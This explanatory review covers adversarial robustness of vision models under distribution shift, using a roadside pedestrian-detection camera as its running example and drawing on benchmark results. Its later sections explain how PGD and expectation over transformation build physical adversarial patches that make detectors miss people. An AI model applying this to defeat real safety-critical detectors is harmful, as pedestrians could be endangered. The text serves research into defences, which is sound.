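# Adversarial Robustness of Vision Models under Distribution Shift in Edge and Networked Deployments

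## What are adversarial attacks and distribution shift, and what changes at the edge?

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. A vision model (a neural network that takes in images and returns labels or the positions of objects) can face both at once, and one that works outdoors, on a camera, vehicle, drone or roadside unit, has little protection from either. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that work on adversarial robustness typically tests a model only on data from the same distribution as its training data.

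A camera at a road junction might be connected to a small computer running a model that detects pedestrians and cyclists and warns approaching vehicles. The model was trained on clear daytime images, but now it has to work on a foggy morning, while someone at the junction wants it to miss a pedestrian. The attacker is hypothetical, but *CLIFE* (Bang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real roadside system of this kind, deployed at 12 signalised intersections in Chattanooga. It combines a camera with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by laser, on a single embedded device without using the cloud.

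### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. In the best-known kind, the change is too small for a person to notice. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe such inputs as the worst case of ordinary noise, easy to compute but unlikely to occur by chance unless the change is large. Random testing is therefore a poor way to find them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, even a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure. An attacker searches for failures deliberately, and testers can do the same. This is useful even if nobody ever attacks the system, because a system that withstands a deliberate search will probably also withstand random disturbances.

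Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, the claim is either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. At the junction, the attacker may accept any mistake or may want a particular one, such as a pedestrian labelled as a lamp post. The direction of the error also matters, because missing a pedestrian can lead to a death, while detecting one who isn't there mostly holds up traffic.

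What the attacker is able to change usually takes the form of a perturbation bound, written ε. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the bound requires

$$\lVert x' - x\rVert_p \le \varepsilon,$$

where p names the norm, that is, the way of measuring the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm no single pixel value may move by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker can spend the allowance on a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, use an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger ImageNet collection. With brightness stored on a scale from 0 to 255, a bound of 8/255 lets each colour value of each pixel move by eight levels.

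A person standing at the junction cannot adjust every pixel by eight levels, but they can wear a jacket printed with an adversarial patch, a pattern that causes errors when a camera sees it. An attacker can print anything within the patch's area, so the natural limit is on its size. The pattern also has to keep working as the wearer moves and the light changes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this requirement for ShapeShifter, a physical attack on object detectors that had to work across different viewing distances, angles and lighting, and despite the camera's limitations. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm bounds match real threats badly, but defend them as a minimum test because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. However, a good score under an ℓ∞ bound does not show that the model would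 resist the patch on the jacket.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none, though they may be able to submit images and observe the outputs. NIST calls attacks between these two grey-box, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. The two main black-box methods are to query the model repeatedly and work out from its outputs which changes help, or to build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the result transfers to the real one.

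Because these choices differ so much, a success rate means little on its own. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that act in the physical world, notes that rates from different threat models are not comparable. For example, the success rates of a patch that degrades a detector and of a hidden trigger that produces one chosen output measure different risks.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

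The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. An attacker who has the model can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction, pulls back any pixel that has gone past the bound, and repeats. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, one step is

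$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, y the correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and α the step size. The function sgn keeps only the sign of the gradient, so each pixel moves by exactly α up or down. The set 𝒮 contains all changes within ε, and Π projects the image back into the allowed region around the original. With ε at 8/255 and α at 2/255, a pixel that moves in the same direction four times reaches its limit and can then only stay or move back. The attack increases the loss, but its name includes "descent" because this is equivalent to descending the negative of the loss. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε.

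For the jacket, the attacker would update only the pixels inside the pattern. They would also average the gradient over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions, a technique called expectation over transformation.

PGD can prove that a model is vulnerable at a given image by producing an altered version that the model misclassifies. If the search fails, a harmful change may still exist. Croce and colleagues therefore treat robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack, as an upper bound on the true figure. Stronger attacks give a tighter bound. Certificates provide a lower bound by proving that no harmful change exists within some distance of an image.

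Some defences also make a model look robust without removing its adversarial examples. They flatten or scramble the gradient that PGD follows, so PGD fails to find the examples. This effect is known as gradient masking. An attacker who understands it can recover a usable direction by querying the model or by attacking through a different loss function. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, and Carlini and colleagues regard evaluation against anything weaker as of very limited use. They apply a rule from cryptography, that the defender should assume the attacker knows the whole method and may keep secret only what is easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image.

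Adversarial training turns the attack into a way of teaching the model. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ within the bound that most increases the current model's loss. The trainer's task in the outer part is to choose parameters that keep the average of this worst-case loss low. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each image in a batch, then updates the parameters using the altered images and their correct labels. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven forward-backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

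If the program could solve the inner problem exactly, a small enough loss would guarantee that no allowed change fools the model on the training images. It cannot do so because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points and found that the peaks it reached had similar heights, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is a reason for confidence, but Brau and colleagues correctly add that the search may still miss the worst case, and training would then minimise an underestimate of the worst loss.

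Another limit of the formula is that it averages only over P, the training distribution. For the roadside camera, P consists of clear daytime images, so neither the attacker's problem nor the trainer's includes fog.

### Forms of distribution shift

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts from real applications, offer a convenient way to write the problem down. They treat data as a mixture of domains, where a domain might be one camera, one region or one year. Training data have one set of mixing weights and test data another:

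$$P^{\mathrm{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\mathrm{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\mathrm{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\mathrm{test}} P_d.$$

Koh and colleagues use the term subpopulation shift for cases where the training and deployment data contain the same domains in different proportions. For example, fog might appear in one training image in a hundred but in half the images from a week in November. If the training set contains no fog at all, the problem is what they call domain generalisation, where the model must handle a domain absent from its training data. The roadside camera is a case of domain generalisation, which is the harder problem.

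Shifts also differ in their source. Image corruption degrades the picture without changing the scene. Fog, for example, lowers contrast so that edges become harder to recognise, scatters light into halos around street lamps and headlights, and can leave condensation on the lens, according to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026). To imitate such effects in benchmarks, Li and colleagues use 15 corruption types, including noise, blur, fog, snow and compression, each at five levels of severity. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses a generative model to produce images with 14 shifts in weather and style, also at five levels.

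A new place or a new camera changes the scene itself. If the city copies the junction's model to a second junction, the background and mounting height will be different, and perhaps the lens too. To test this kind of shift, Koh and colleagues include photographs from 323 wildlife camera traps and keep some cameras only for the test set. They warn that robustness to one form of shift may not carry over to another, so a model can cope with corrupted images and still do badly on a new dataset.

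Gradual drift has no clear starting date. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, mention lighting, user behaviour, and sensor and hardware characteristics among the things that change over time. A test in the week of installation would not detect later changes at the junction, such as a dirtier lens, trees growing into the view and more people riding electric scooters.

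Adhikarla and colleagues also count adversarial perturbation as a kind of distribution shift, which is correct in a broad sense. Separating the two is more useful here because they call for different scores. Fog doesn't target a model's weaknesses, so it makes sense to score the model on its average performance in fog. An attacker chooses perturbations to exploit those weaknesses, so the sensible score is the model's worst-case performance.

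### Four kinds of error

Let f be the model, P the distribution of clear daytime images with their correct labels, and Q the distribution of foggy ones. The model has two error rates on each distribution, one without an attacker and one with an attacker, for four in total.

| Quantity | Definition | What it measures at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Error on P | $\Pr_{P}[f(x)\neq y]$ | How often the model errs on new clear images |
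| Error on Q | $\Pr_{Q}[f(x)\neq y]$ | How often it errs on foggy images |
| Worst-case error on P | $\Pr_{P}[\exists\,\delta\in\mathcal{S}: f(x+\delta)\neq y]$ | How often some allowed change makes it err on a clear image |
| Worst-case error on Q | $\Pr_{Q}[\exists\,\delta\in\mathcal{S}: f(x+\delta)\neq y]$ | How often some allowed change makes it err on a foggy image |

Ordinary testing estimates the error on P. Studies of distribution shift estimate the error on both P and Q, and most studies of adversarial robustness estimate the ordinary and worst-case errors on P. The camera's owner needs to know the worst-case error on Q, which cannot be determined from the other three.

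The first three quantities do give a lower bound on the worst-case error on Q. An attacker can always choose to change nothing, so the worst-case error is at least the plain error on Q. It can take almost any value above that. As an invented example, suppose two models both misclassify 5% of clear images and 10% of foggy ones, and an attacker can raise the error on clear images to 40% for both. In the first model, every foggy image that it classifies correctly lies more than ε from the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the model's answer changes. The attacker therefore gains nothing in fog, and the worst-case error there stays at 10%. In the second model, every such image lies within ε of the boundary, so the worst-case error is 100%. The two models would score the same in any evaluation that measures only the first three quantities.

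The worst-case error on P would be a good guide to the worst-case error on Q if the two distributions were close, because the errors can differ by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance is the largest difference in the probabilities that the distributions assign to any one event. Clear and foggy images are easy to tell apart, so the distance between their distributions is close to its maximum of 1 and the bound is uninformative. Robustness under such a shift therefore has to be measured, and Li and colleagues found substantial losses when they measured it.

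Interpreting ε on Q is also difficult. Croce and colleagues use values from the literature that should be small enough to preserve the true label of every in-distribution input. Fog lowers contrast, so a change of eight brightness levels is larger relative to what remains of a pedestrian's outline. Keeping ε fixed makes the errors on P and Q comparable, but the attacker's task may not be equally difficult on both.

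### What the edge and the network change

An edge device runs the model where the data are produced, with limited memory, power and time. Running it there gives faster answers and leaves less data to transmit, according to *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026), an account of a European research project. The device's limits also affect security. Engineers compress the model to fit it onto the device, for example by removing parameters (pruning) or storing numbers with fewer bits (quantisation), so the deployed model is not quite the same as the one tested in the laboratory. Any defence that runs alongside the model must share its time and power.

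Physical access matters at least as much. A roadside cabinet is easier to reach than a locked data centre. An attacker can put things in front of the camera, and one who opens the cabinet and copies the model can then mount a white-box attack instead of a black-box one. No operator compares each frame with the street, and no correct labels arrive during operation, so a rise in errors can go unnoticed for some time. Anyone who does notice may blame fog rather than an attack.

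Networking gives an attacker more to target. The roadside node in *Edge-AI Perception Node for Cooperative Road-Safety Enforcement and Connected-Vehicle Integration* (2026) sends its detections to a broker, a server that relays them to other roadside units and to receivers in vehicles. The whole path takes less than 100 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to check a message. In collaborative perception, several vehicles or sensors combine their observations into one picture of the scene. This can help a driver see round a corner, but it also lets a false report from one device enter a picture that other devices rely on.

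Devices may also share a model. If every junction in a city runs the same one, an attacker who copies it from one cabinet can prepare white-box attacks on all of them. In federated learning, devices share updates too. Many devices train one model together, each sending a server the changes it computed from its own images, while the images stay local. This would be an attractive way to train the cameras' model to handle fog, because some junctions get far more fog than others. NIST classes malicious updates in such a system as model poisoning, which is an attack on training, whereas adversarial examples attack a model already in service.

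A bound ε on pixel changes does not cover forged messages or poisoned updates. The threat model for a networked camera therefore has to specify not only ε but also how many devices the attacker controls, what those devices may send, and at what stage they may send it.

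## Does adversarial robustness survive a change of data?

An adversarially trained model usually keeps some robustness on data unlike its training data, but less than it has on its own test set. How much it keeps depends heavily on the shift. In published experiments, models have kept from less than a tenth to about four-fifths of their robust accuracy.

### How OODRobustBench scores a model

OODRobustBench (Li et al., 2024) estimates the worst-case error on shifted data for 706 models. Of these, 396 were trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255), 239 to resist ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.5), and 56 to resist ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet (ε = 4/255). The other 15 were trained against different attacks or image corruption. Li and colleagues took 187 of the models from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest themselves.

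The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts. Fifteen are the corruptions from the previous section, and eight are natural shifts, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The natural shifts include new images of the same classes, paintings and other artistic versions of the objects, and photographs that vary the background and viewpoint. Each corruption has five levels, so each model is tested on 75 corrupted test sets, four natural ones and the original. The attack uses the same norm and ε on all 80 as in the model's training.

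Running AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, 80 times per model would take too long, so Li and colleagues used a method about 32 times faster. On the original test data, its results differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 percentage points on average.

A separate part of the benchmark keeps the original images but changes the attack. It uses six attacks, none of them patch attacks, that most of the models were not trained against. Two keep the pixel-wise bound but use a larger ε or a different norm. Two limit the change by a learned measure of how different two images look, one alters colours, and one bends the image slightly.

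The score under dataset shift gives equal weight to corruptions and natural shifts:

$$R_{\text{shift}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{75}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\sum_{j=1}^{5} R_{ij} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} R_k\right).$$

Here R_ij is robust accuracy under corruption i at severity j, and R_k is robust accuracy on natural dataset k. The score against unforeseen attacks is the unweighted mean of robust accuracy across the six attacks, and the overall score is the mean of the dataset-shift and unforeseen-attack scores. Fog makes up only a thirtieth of the dataset-shift score. If a model's robust accuracy in fog fell from 45% to zero, its dataset-shift score would fall by 1.5 points. An operator of a foggy junction therefore needs the separate result for fog.

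### How much robustness the models lose

The table gives the average loss of robust accuracy in each setting, in percentage points. It also gives the ceiling Li and colleagues predict for existing methods, which the next part explains.

| Training setting | Mean loss, dataset shift | Mean loss, unforeseen attacks | Ceiling, dataset shift | Ceiling, unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 | 66% | 52% |
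| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 42 | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 | 43% | 52% |

The 42-point loss is probably due partly to the choice of attacks. Models in that setting were trained against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, and one of the unforeseen attacks is an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.7, more than three times the size used in training.

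Losses under individual shifts also differ a lot from the average. For the ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10, the mean loss is 30 points in fog, 32 under reduced contrast and 38 on artistic versions of the objects.

Some models collapse under noise. The worst is a model trained with HAT, a variant of adversarial training meant to preserve more ordinary accuracy. It loses 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, and is left with about 15%. It ranks 22nd on the original data but 57th overall. HAT itself is probably not the cause, since three other models trained with it do not collapse. However, the collapse appeared consistently in models trained with either of two data augmentation schemes, AutoAugment and IDBH. Li and colleagues suspect an image transformation that only these two schemes use, but did not identify it. Testing on clear images would not have revealed the problem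 in any of these cases.

### What the straight line implies

Li and colleagues report that more robust models lose more robustness under shift. This is true in percentage points. Their top CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ attack falls from 70.7% to 40.1% overall, a loss of 30.6 points, while the weakest model they list falls from 43.3% to 25.0%, a loss of 18.3 points. However, the two models lose almost the same share of their initial robustness, 43% and 42%.

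The overall scores also don't show that the top model loses a smaller share of its robustness than the weakest on new images, but a larger share against new attacks. Under dataset shift alone, the top model falls to 44.4%, losing 37% of its robustness, and the weakest falls to 25.3%, losing 42%. Against unforeseen attacks, the top model falls to 35.8%, losing 49%, and the weakest falls to 24.8%, losing 43%. These are only two models, but ImageNet looks similar under dataset shift, where the top model loses 61% of its robustness and the twentieth loses 68%.

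The rest follows from the shape of the relationship. Across models, robust accuracy on shifted data lies close to a straight line in robust accuracy on the original data:

$$R_{\text{out}} = a\,R_{\text{in}} + b.$$

The loss in points is then (1 − a)R_in − b, which grows with R_in if the slope a is below one. So the finding that more robust models lose more points shows only that the slope is below one, not that those models are more fragile. The share of robustness a model keeps is a + b/R_in, which rises with R_in when b is negative and falls when b is positive. A line through the two CIFAR-10 models has a slope of about 0.7 and a negative b under dataset shift, and a slope of about 0.4 and a positive b against unforeseen attacks.

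A linear relationship means constant returns, although Li and colleagues describe the progress so far as bringing diminishing returns. Each extra point of robustness on the original data adds *a* points on shifted data, however robust the model already is. But the slope *a* can be very small. For fog on ImageNet it is roughly 0.1, so a gain of ten points on clear images brings about one point in fog.

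The predicted ceiling comes from extending the line to a model with 100% robust accuracy on the original data, where R_out is 100a + b. For ImageNet under dataset shift, this gives 43%. This prediction needs some caution because it extends the line 40 points beyond the top ImageNet model's robust accuracy of 59.8%. The endpoint is also out of reach at present, since robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, which is 78.9% for that model. The 43% is best read as what to expect if existing methods keep improving and nothing else changes, not as a limit on what a new method could do.

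The line predicts robustness better for some shifts than for others. R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, is above 0.9 for most dataset shifts. It is relatively low for noise, fog, contrast and some of the natural shifts, and in several of these cases it drops further when Li and colleagues leave out the weaker models. Robustness in fog is thus hardest to predict for the best models, which are the ones an operator would want to install.

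How well robustness to one attack predicts robustness to another also varies. Robustness under one pixel-wise bound predicts robustness under another fairly well, with R² above 0.7. But it barely predicts robustness to bending the image or to one of the perceptual attacks, where R² for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models is close to zero.

Li and colleagues compared how often pairs of robust models give the same answer on attacked images. Agreement on shifted data was also linear in agreement on the original data, with an R² of 0.99 for a fresh collection of CIFAR-10 images and 0.95 for impulse noise. Earlier work on ordinary accuracy used the same pattern to estimate performance without labels, so this result could help where nobody labels the incoming images. However, the evidence is limited because it covers only two shifts, and fog is not one of them.

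To find methods that do better than the line predicts, Li and colleagues subtract the prediction from each model's actual score:

$$R' = R_{\text{out}} - (a\,R_{\text{in}} + b).$$

A positive R′ means the model lies above the line. Under dataset shift, hardly any method gains more than a point or two, but against unforeseen attacks, three variants of adversarial training reach an R′ of 9 to 16 points. The unforeseen attacks all use gradients, so testing these three variants with adaptive attacks would help rule out gradient masking.

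Methods built only for natural shift, such as fog, do not help against an attacker. CARD-Deck, which led RobustBench's ranking for corrupted images, classifies 83.5% of shifted images correctly, but only 0.5% when they are also attacked.

### Training on several domains

All these models learned from a single source of data. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained models on several domains and tested them on another that was left out of training. They used four standard collections for this kind of test. PACS, for example, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and a model might be trained on three of these and tested on the fourth. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on a mixture of clean and attacked images, with an ℓ∞ bound of 2/255 on the attacks.

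One study concludes that adversarial robustness carries over to unseen domains. A model trained on tissue images from four hospitals kept a robust accuracy of 61% on images from a fifth, and much of the certified accuracy also carried over on PACS.

The table compares their results with those of Li and colleagues' top models under dataset shift. The last column shows robust accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, which is the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack.

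| Data and ε | Accuracy, original → shifted | Robust accuracy, original → shifted | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.2 → 76.0% | 70.7 → 44.4% | 76 → 58% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.9 → 45.8% | 59.8 → 23.6% | 76 → 51% |
| PACS, 2/255 | 92.8 → 75.3% | 76.0 → 56.7% | 82 → 75% |
| OfficeHome, 2/255 | 72.0 → 52.2% | 52.3 → 34.0% | 73 → 65% |
| VLCS, 2/255 | 79.7 → 69.2% | 58.8 → 47.1% | 74 → 68% |
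| Hospitals, 2/255 | 95.3 → 91.4% | 83.3 → 61.0% | 87 → 67% |
| TerraIncognita, 2/255 | 71.6 → 27.5% | 52.9 → 4.0% | 74 → 14% |

Robust accuracy can fall because the model makes more ordinary mistakes, or because its correct answers become easier to overturn. On PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, most of the loss comes from ordinary mistakes, and the answers that remain correct are nearly as hard to attack as before. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both effects are large. At the new hospital, ordinary accuracy drops by only four points, but the share of correct answers that an attacker can overturn rises from 13% to 33%. Someone monitoring only the ordinary accuracy of a deployed model could therefore conclude that it works well and miss the loss of robustness.

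TerraIncognita is a clear exception to the general conclusion, because robustness almost disappears when the location changes. It consists of wildlife photographs from camera traps, and the new domain is a new location, so it is the closest of these collections to moving a roadside model to another junction. TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training, raises robustness at the new location only from 4.0% to 5.5%.

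The two designs differ in too many ways to credit training on several domains for the better results on the other collections. Alhamoud and colleagues used a smaller ε, began with a pre-trained network and tested different kinds of shift. Isolating the effect would require training the same network with the same ε on one domain and on several, then attacking both versions on the same unseen domain.

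In both studies, models that were more robust on the original data were generally more robust on new data too. Improving robustness on the original data therefore usually helps on new data, though the gain can be small.

### Reliance on spurious features

On TerraIncognita, adversarial training also lowered ordinary accuracy at the new location, from 44.1% with normal training to 27.5%. Some of this drop is the loss of accuracy that usually comes with robustness, since accuracy at the original locations fell too. Another possible cause is that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features, which correlate with the correct label in the training data but do not determine it. The background behind a fixed camera is an obvious candidate, though Alhamoud and colleagues did not test this explanation.

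Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed adversarial training in linear regression, with core features that determine the answer and spurious ones that only correlate with it. They found that training with ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks increases reliance on the spurious features. Training with ℓ∞ attacks does so only if the spurious features have a larger scale than the core ones.

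The reason is easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose that nearly every pedestrian in the training images is on a striped crossing. A linear model has two features, the person's outline and the stripes, each with the value +1 when present and −1 when absent. It should output +1 for a pedestrian. Putting a weight of 1 on the outline and 0 on the stripes works, and so does putting ½ on each, as long as the two agree. An attacker who can change the features by ε in the ℓp norm can move the output by at most

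$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} |w^{\top}\delta| = \varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1.$$

With all the weight on the outline, an attack of size ε can change the output by at most ε under every norm. With the weight split evenly, the maximum change is 0.5ε for an ℓ1 attack, 0.71ε for an ℓ2 attack and still ε for an ℓ∞ attack. Adversarial training favours splitting the weight because it makes the model harder to attack under ℓ1 and ℓ2. If the stripes' values were doubled to +2 and −2, a weight of ½ on the stripes alone would give the right output and also halve the effect of an ℓ∞ attack.

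When the same model moves to a junction without stripes, the outline contributes +½ and the missing stripes contribute −½, so the total is zero and favors neither class. Moayeri and colleagues also found the converse, that spurious correlations can improve adversarial robustness as long as they persist in the test data. In the example, the stripes are useful extra evidence as long as every junction has them.

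A paper from January 2026 shows that the trade-off does not always hold. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study a classifier with one core and one spurious feature. The core feature always matches the label, while the spurious one matches it with probability ζ. Each feature forms two Gaussian clusters, and its separability, m₁ for the core feature and m₂ for the spurious one, measures how far apart the clusters are relative to their spread. The best linear classifier puts a relative weight τ on the spurious feature. Without perturbations, its accuracy is

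$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1+\operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{m_1 \pm \tau m_2}{\sqrt{2(m_1+\tau^2 m_2)}}\right)\right],$$

with a plus sign for images where the two features agree and a minus sign where they conflict. The function erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1 and turns distances between Gaussian clusters into probabilities. The weight solves

$$\tau=\tanh\left(\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\zeta}{1-\zeta}-\frac{\tau m_1m_2}{m_1+\tau^2m_2}\right).$$

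If ζ is 0.5, the spurious feature carries no information and τ is zero. If ζ is 0.95 and both separabilities are 1, τ is about 0.76. The classifier is then right on 92% of images where the features agree but only 58% where they conflict. Its accuracy is 90% on training data, where the features agree in 95% of images, but 75% on balanced data, which is worse than the 84% it would reach by ignoring the spurious feature.

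Adversarial training changes the data while the model learns, which makes it hard to analyse. Wang and colleagues split it into two steps. They train one classifier on clean data, use its gradient to perturb that data, and train a new classifier on the result. They compare the two classifiers on balanced data. When the spurious feature is easier to separate than the core one and the spurious correlation is strong, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations can both reduce accuracy, which is the known trade-off. But ℓ∞ perturbations can increase accuracy when the correlation is moderate, or when it is strong but the core feature is easier to separate.

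A rough explanation is that an ℓ∞ perturbation moves both features by the same amount. The feature with the weaker average signal loses a larger share of that signal, so the new classifier relies on it less. A spurious feature has a weak average signal if it often disagrees with the label or if its clusters are close together. An ℓ2 perturbation instead moves each feature in proportion to its weight in the first classifier. That classifier gives the core feature more weight relative to its average signal, so the core feature loses the larger share.

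Wang and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with two features and a linear classifier. Both the two-step method and ordinary adversarial training, which uses a new perturbation at every step, matched the predictions. The theory explains well when the trade-off should appear, but nobody can yet use it to decide how to train the roadside model. As they acknowledge, separability is difficult to measure in real images, and their main theoretical results use a very small ε of 0.01.

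The effect of adversarial training probably depends on how closely the shift resembles the perturbations used in training. Adversarial training tends to improve accuracy on corrupted images, and it lowered ordinary accuracy at the unseen hospital by only two points, perhaps because differences between hospitals look somewhat like pixel changes. The danger of relying on spurious features is greater when the background changes, which does not resemble a pixel change.

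### Whether scale has changed the trend

Using much larger models and training sets is an obvious way to try to rise above the line. CLIP, which was trained to match a huge number of images with their captions, is a precedent for ordinary accuracy. It does much better on several shifted versions of ImageNet than other models with the same accuracy on the original. Later work attributes this advantage mainly to the diversity of CLIP's training data.

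The largest models in the 2024 benchmark show no such jump in adversarial robustness. Li and colleagues compare CIFAR-10 models of one family with 36 million and 415 million parameters. The larger model's robust accuracy is 3.9 points higher on the original data and 2.9 points higher under dataset shift, but it sits only 0.42 points above the line, compared with 0.35 for the smaller model. Against unforeseen attacks it gains only 0.3 points and ends up 1.2 points below the line. Extra training data has a similar effect. It raised one model's robust accuracy under dataset shift by about seven points, half a point more than the line predicted. In these experiments, scale improves robustness under dataset shift by about as much as the line predicts.

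*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) confirms that attacks succeed less often on models with more training data, and finds that larger models within a family can be more robust too. The training method also matters. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, does best, and CLIP models follow the scaling trend less closely than expected. But a lower attack success rate doesn't show that a model has departed from the line relating robust accuracy on original data to robust accuracy on shifted data. Showing that requires measuring both. According to the review of earlier vision research in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), more pre-training data and deeper or wider networks all improved robustness, but studies of how robustness grows with computing power concluded that scale alone is not a full solution.

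CLIP's advantage also does not extend to every new task. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, adapted CLIP to new tasks and found that even a mild shift of a kind rare in its pre-training could cause a larger drop in performance than in models trained from scratch. They also tested how quickly networks fail as noise increases on images of handwritten digits. The best ordinarily trained small networks classified 78% correctly at a medium noise level and 48% one level higher. Over the same two levels, a much larger network fell from 97% to 84%, but it then fell to 55% at the next level, so its size delayed the failure without preventing it. These experiments involved no attacker, so they are evidence only about the part of the loss that comes from ordinary mistakes.

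How people adapt a large model may matter more than its size. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) applies adversarial training to CLIP but keeps CLIP's original training objective, which pulls matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Most earlier work switched to an ordinary classification objective at this stage. The paper is the most direct recent attempt to improve both kinds of robustness in a large pre-trained model, and it reports significantly better robustness across new datasets and domain shifts.

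Whether such models lie above the 2024 line is still unknown. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) notes that there is not yet a comprehensive evaluation of fine-tuned models across attacks and data distributions. Settling the question would require testing adversarially trained versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and their successors on the 80 attacked test sets, checking R′, and knowing what was in the models' training data. A model trained on millions of foggy photographs may do well in fog because fog is no longer a shift for it. That would help the roadside camera but would be little evidence of how the model would handle the next unfamiliar condition.

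## Do attacks survive a change of scene, camera or image processing?

Distribution shift is a problem for attackers too. They design adversarial patches using stored images, but a patch has to fool a particular camera, on a street and in light the attacker may never have seen. Patches often still work under such changes if the attacker prepared for them. How much harm they can do also depends on the system around the model, and attacks that worked well in the laboratory have often been much less effective against commercial systems.

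### How expectation over transformation works

An attacker who ran PGD on one photograph of the junction and printed the result would probably be disappointed. The calculation assumes that every pixel stays where it was, and a wearer who turns slightly moves all of them. Expectation over transformation drops this assumption by optimising the pattern over many random versions of many scenes:

$$\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[L_s\big(f(x_{p,t})\big)\right],\qquad x_{p,t}=(1-t(m))\,x+t(m)\,t(p).$$

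Here p is the patch, x is an image from the attacker's collection and t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness. The mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, so the second equation pastes the transformed patch over the image. L_s is a score that is high when the model detects the person.

In each round, the program draws a batch of images and picks a random transformation for each one. It pastes in the patch, runs the model and computes how each pixel of the patch affects the score. It then averages these gradients over the batch and changes the patch slightly to lower the score.

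The averaging makes the patch work elsewhere. Suppose that brightening one pixel lowers the score by 3 when the wearer stands upright but raises it by 3 when they lean. The two effects cancel, so the program leaves that pixel alone. If another change lowers the score by 1 in both positions, the program makes it. After many rounds, the patch consists mostly of features that work at most angles and on most backgrounds, so a new street is much like another random draw. As with training a model, success is not guaranteed in conditions unlike those in the collection.

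Some patterns do work beyond the distances they were designed for. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes patterned umbrellas that attack drones programmed to follow a person. The footage used to make the patterns came from a DJI Mini 4 Pro, which tracks people from at most 20 metres away. The umbrellas worked throughout that range, and several still worked at 30 to 40 metres.

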